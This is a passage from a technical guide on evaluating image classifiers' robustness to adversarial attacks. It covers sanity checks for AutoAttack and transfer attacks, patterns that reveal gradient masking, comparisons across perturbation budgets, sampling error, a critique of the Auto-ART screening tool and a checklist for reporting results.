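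**An unlimited attack should reduce accuracy to 0%.** At 255/255, the attacker can replace a photograph of a shoe with one of a lamp. Even at 128/255, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square. The model then has to give them all the same answer, so with ten equally common categories, accuracy above 10% means the attack isn't working.

**White-box attacks should do at least as well as transfer attacks**, because an attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can. Here the success rates are 40.0% for AutoAttack and 23.0% for transfer from the three surrogates combined. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image and looking for a common feature in the exceptions, which are the images that only transfer attacks fool. Three exceptions among 820 images are too few to suggest a serious fault, but thirty would need an explanation.

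**More iterations should barely change robust accuracy.** Doubling APGD's steps from 100 to 200 lowers the invented model's robust accuracy from 49.2% to 49.0%. A large drop would mean the first run had stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who can compute 100 steps can almost always compute 1,000, so a threat model seldom justifies a short run. They add that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Square's 5,000 queries in AutoAttack may therefore be too few, even when APGD has converged.

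For MI-FGSM, the tester has to keep α fixed during this check and clip the image to the budget.

Two more checks are easy to run. An iterative attack should succeed more often than a one-step attack. If it doesn't, it has probably become stuck. Random noise within the perturbation budget also shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points per image.

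Passing all these checks doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass their whole list. If the attack uses half the intended ε, for example, accuracy still falls as ε grows and the attack still converges. Running the same code on an undefended network wouldn't expose the error either, because that network usually fails at half the budget too, so the tester still has to measure the perturbations in the saved files.

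### Common patterns and their causes

In this table, a strong attack is one that leaves low accuracy.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack weak, MI-FGSM strong | Gradient masking, or a wrapper with the wrong model or scale | Compare the wrapper with the deployed system, then try BPDA or another loss |
| AutoAttack strong, MI-FGSM weak | A poor surrogate, or an attacker with too little information | Use a surrogate closer to the target |
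| Both weak | Real robustness, or the same error in both runs | Measure the files and run an unlimited attack |
| Both strong | Little robustness, or changes larger than the budget | Measure the files |
| APGD on cross-entropy weak, targeted APGD strong | Logits so large that the gradient rounds to zero | Rely on the logit-based loss |
| Square stronger than the gradient attacks | Gradient masking | Design an adaptive attack |
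| Strong in the attack code, weak on saved files | Rounding, random outputs or different preprocessing | Put the missing step inside the attacked function |
| Accuracy under attack higher than clean accuracy | Different images or a labelling error | Measure both on the same images |

The second pattern is normal. The invented model and most adversarially trained networks show it, and it doesn't mean that either attack went wrong. With this pattern, the company's security depends partly on keeping the weights private.

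The first pattern needs investigating before anyone publishes the results. Carlini and colleagues recommend transfer attacks for this purpose. If a defence adds layers to an ordinary network, they suggest using the network without those layers as one of the surrogates.

### A rate at 16/255 and a score at 4/255

Transfer studies often use a budget of 16/255, while AutoAttack scores for ImageNet models usually use 4/255. Suppose that someone else tests the invented model with MI-FGSM at 16/255 and reports a success rate of 75.0%. Next to AutoAttack's 40.0%, the transfer attack looks almost twice as strong. At equal budgets the order is the other way round:

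| Budget | AutoAttack success rate | MI-FGSM success rate, best surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 16/255 | 97.4% | 75.0% |

Accuracy falls at different rates for different models as the budget ε grows, so each budget needs its own test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that two models' accuracy curves can cross, so their ranking depends on the chosen ε. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also warns against drawing conclusions from a single budget.

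In Torp and colleagues' results, the ranking of two defences reverses as the budget grows. At an L∞ budget of 0.0005, a ResNet-18 defended with RoLSS kept 81.9% accuracy and one defended with BiDO kept 78.4%. At 0.0025, RoLSS kept 0.2% and BiDO 7.5%. At the usual 0.031, both had 0%. The two smaller budgets are less than one brightness level, so these results compare the networks themselves and may not hold for systems that accept only ordinary image files.

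The 49.1% upper bound on the invented model's robust accuracy at 4/255 also holds at 16/255, but the 75.0% transfer rate at 16/255 places no limit on its robust accuracy at 4/255.

Publishing the whole curve is better. APGD needs a separate run for each budget. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change, such as FAB, needs only one run, because the tester can produce the curve by sorting the images by the size of that change. *Adversarial Frontiers* builds its ensembles from attacks of this kind and reports that the ensembles match or beat AutoAttack on most defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* compares attacks by the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a stronger attack.

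### Sampling error

If a tester measures an accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

Near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1 point for 10,000. The invented model's 49.1% therefore has an interval from 46.0% to 52.2%.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling the images. It doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attacks missed, and finding those could only lower the figure. It also assumes a random sample, so it wouldn't apply if the tester had kept only images that every surrogate classifies correctly.

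When two models are tested on the same images, the margin of error on the difference in their scores should be calculated from the images on which their results differ. Suppose the company retrains its network and the new version correctly classifies 511 of the 1,000 images under attack, a gain of 2.0 points. If 40 images are robust only in the new version and 20 only in the old one, the margin is about 1.5 points. That is reasonable evidence of a small improvement, provided the attacks are equally effective against both versions. If the two results had come from separate samples, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and the gain could easily be luck.

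Clean and robust accuracy should also come from the same images. Torp and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 95.0% for an undefended ResNet-18 and a robust accuracy of 95.9% at their smallest budget. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images, but the clean figure came from the test set and the robust one from 1,024 validation images.

### Auto-ART's check for masked gradients

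The RDI score in *Auto-ART* estimates how robust a model is before any attack runs. The tool also tries to detect masked gradients at that stage. Its main signal, FOSC, is the average length of the loss gradient over the test images:

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_2 .$$

A value above 0.1 counts as a signal of masking. The other two signals are a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results and a gradient that changes a lot when the tool adds noise. The tool flags a model if at least two of the three signals exceed their thresholds.

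*Auto-ART* reports that the check flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask their gradients, or 92%. With so few cases, the reported confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. The paper doesn't name the set-ups, and the 0.1 threshold was chosen to reach that detection rate on the same twelve, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would detect masking in new set-ups. All the tests used CIFAR-10.

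FOSC is misleading when gradients vanish, which is one of the most common kinds of masking. A vanished gradient has zero length, so the model gets the safest possible score, 0, as Mahmood and colleagues' ballot classifier would. The noise signal would probably miss the masking too, because a gradient that stays at zero doesn't change. Only the gap between white-box and black-box results would remain, and one signal isn't enough to flag a model.

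A large gradient can also have a harmless cause, because a less robust model can have a loss that rises faster as the pixels change. FOSC exceeded 0.1 for two of ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the two with the lowest robust accuracy. The paper doesn't present a stronger attack that lowers either model's score, so these two high values may be false alarms.

The claimed 30-fold speed-up is hard to assess as well. One passage gives about 12 seconds for RDI and 360 seconds for AutoAttack. A table of running times gives 14.9 seconds for both screening tests on the largest network and 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack, which would be a speed-up of about 360-fold.

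Another problem is that adding weaker attacks can raise the tool's overall security score. The score is the sum of 0.4 times clean accuracy, 0.4 times one minus the average attack success rate, and 0.2 times the share of images with a proof of robustness. With AutoAttack alone and no proofs, the invented model scores 0.57. Adding the three weaker MI-FGSM runs raises the score to 0.66, although the model hasn't changed and the tester has found more adversarial examples.

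*Auto-ART* may help someone with hundreds of models decide which to examine first, but a pass is not a good reason to skip an attack. AutoAttack's warning about zero gradients covers the case where FOSC gives the wrong result.

### What to publish

For the invented model, the essential information fits in a table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong category |
| Attacker's knowledge | All weights and processing for AutoAttack; neither weights nor queries for MI-FGSM |
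| Budget | L∞, 4/255 for pixels in [0,1], applied to the 256 × 256 file |
| Largest measured change | 4 levels in the saved files |
| Input processing | PNG decoding, central crop to 224 × 224, division by 255, normalisation, with software versions |
| Images | 1,000 drawn at random from 10,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 82.0% on those images |
| AutoAttack | Standard version, no warnings, 49.2% before saving |
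| MI-FGSM | Ten steps of 0.4 levels, μ = 1; success rates of 3.0%, 10.0% and 20.0% from three named surrogates |
| Adaptive attack | BPDA through the rounding, on nine images only |
| Robust accuracy | At most 49.1% on these images, sampling margin ±3.1 points |

The report should also include the curve of accuracy against ε and the result of each sanity check, especially any that failed. Carlini and colleagues ask for every attack setting to be reported, above all the number of iterations. They prefer a short table of different, well-tuned attacks to a long table of nearly identical ones.

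They also ask defenders to release the exact model they tested, with its code and a single command that classifies an image using the whole defence. A written description is a poor substitute, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 conference defences as they did attacking them.
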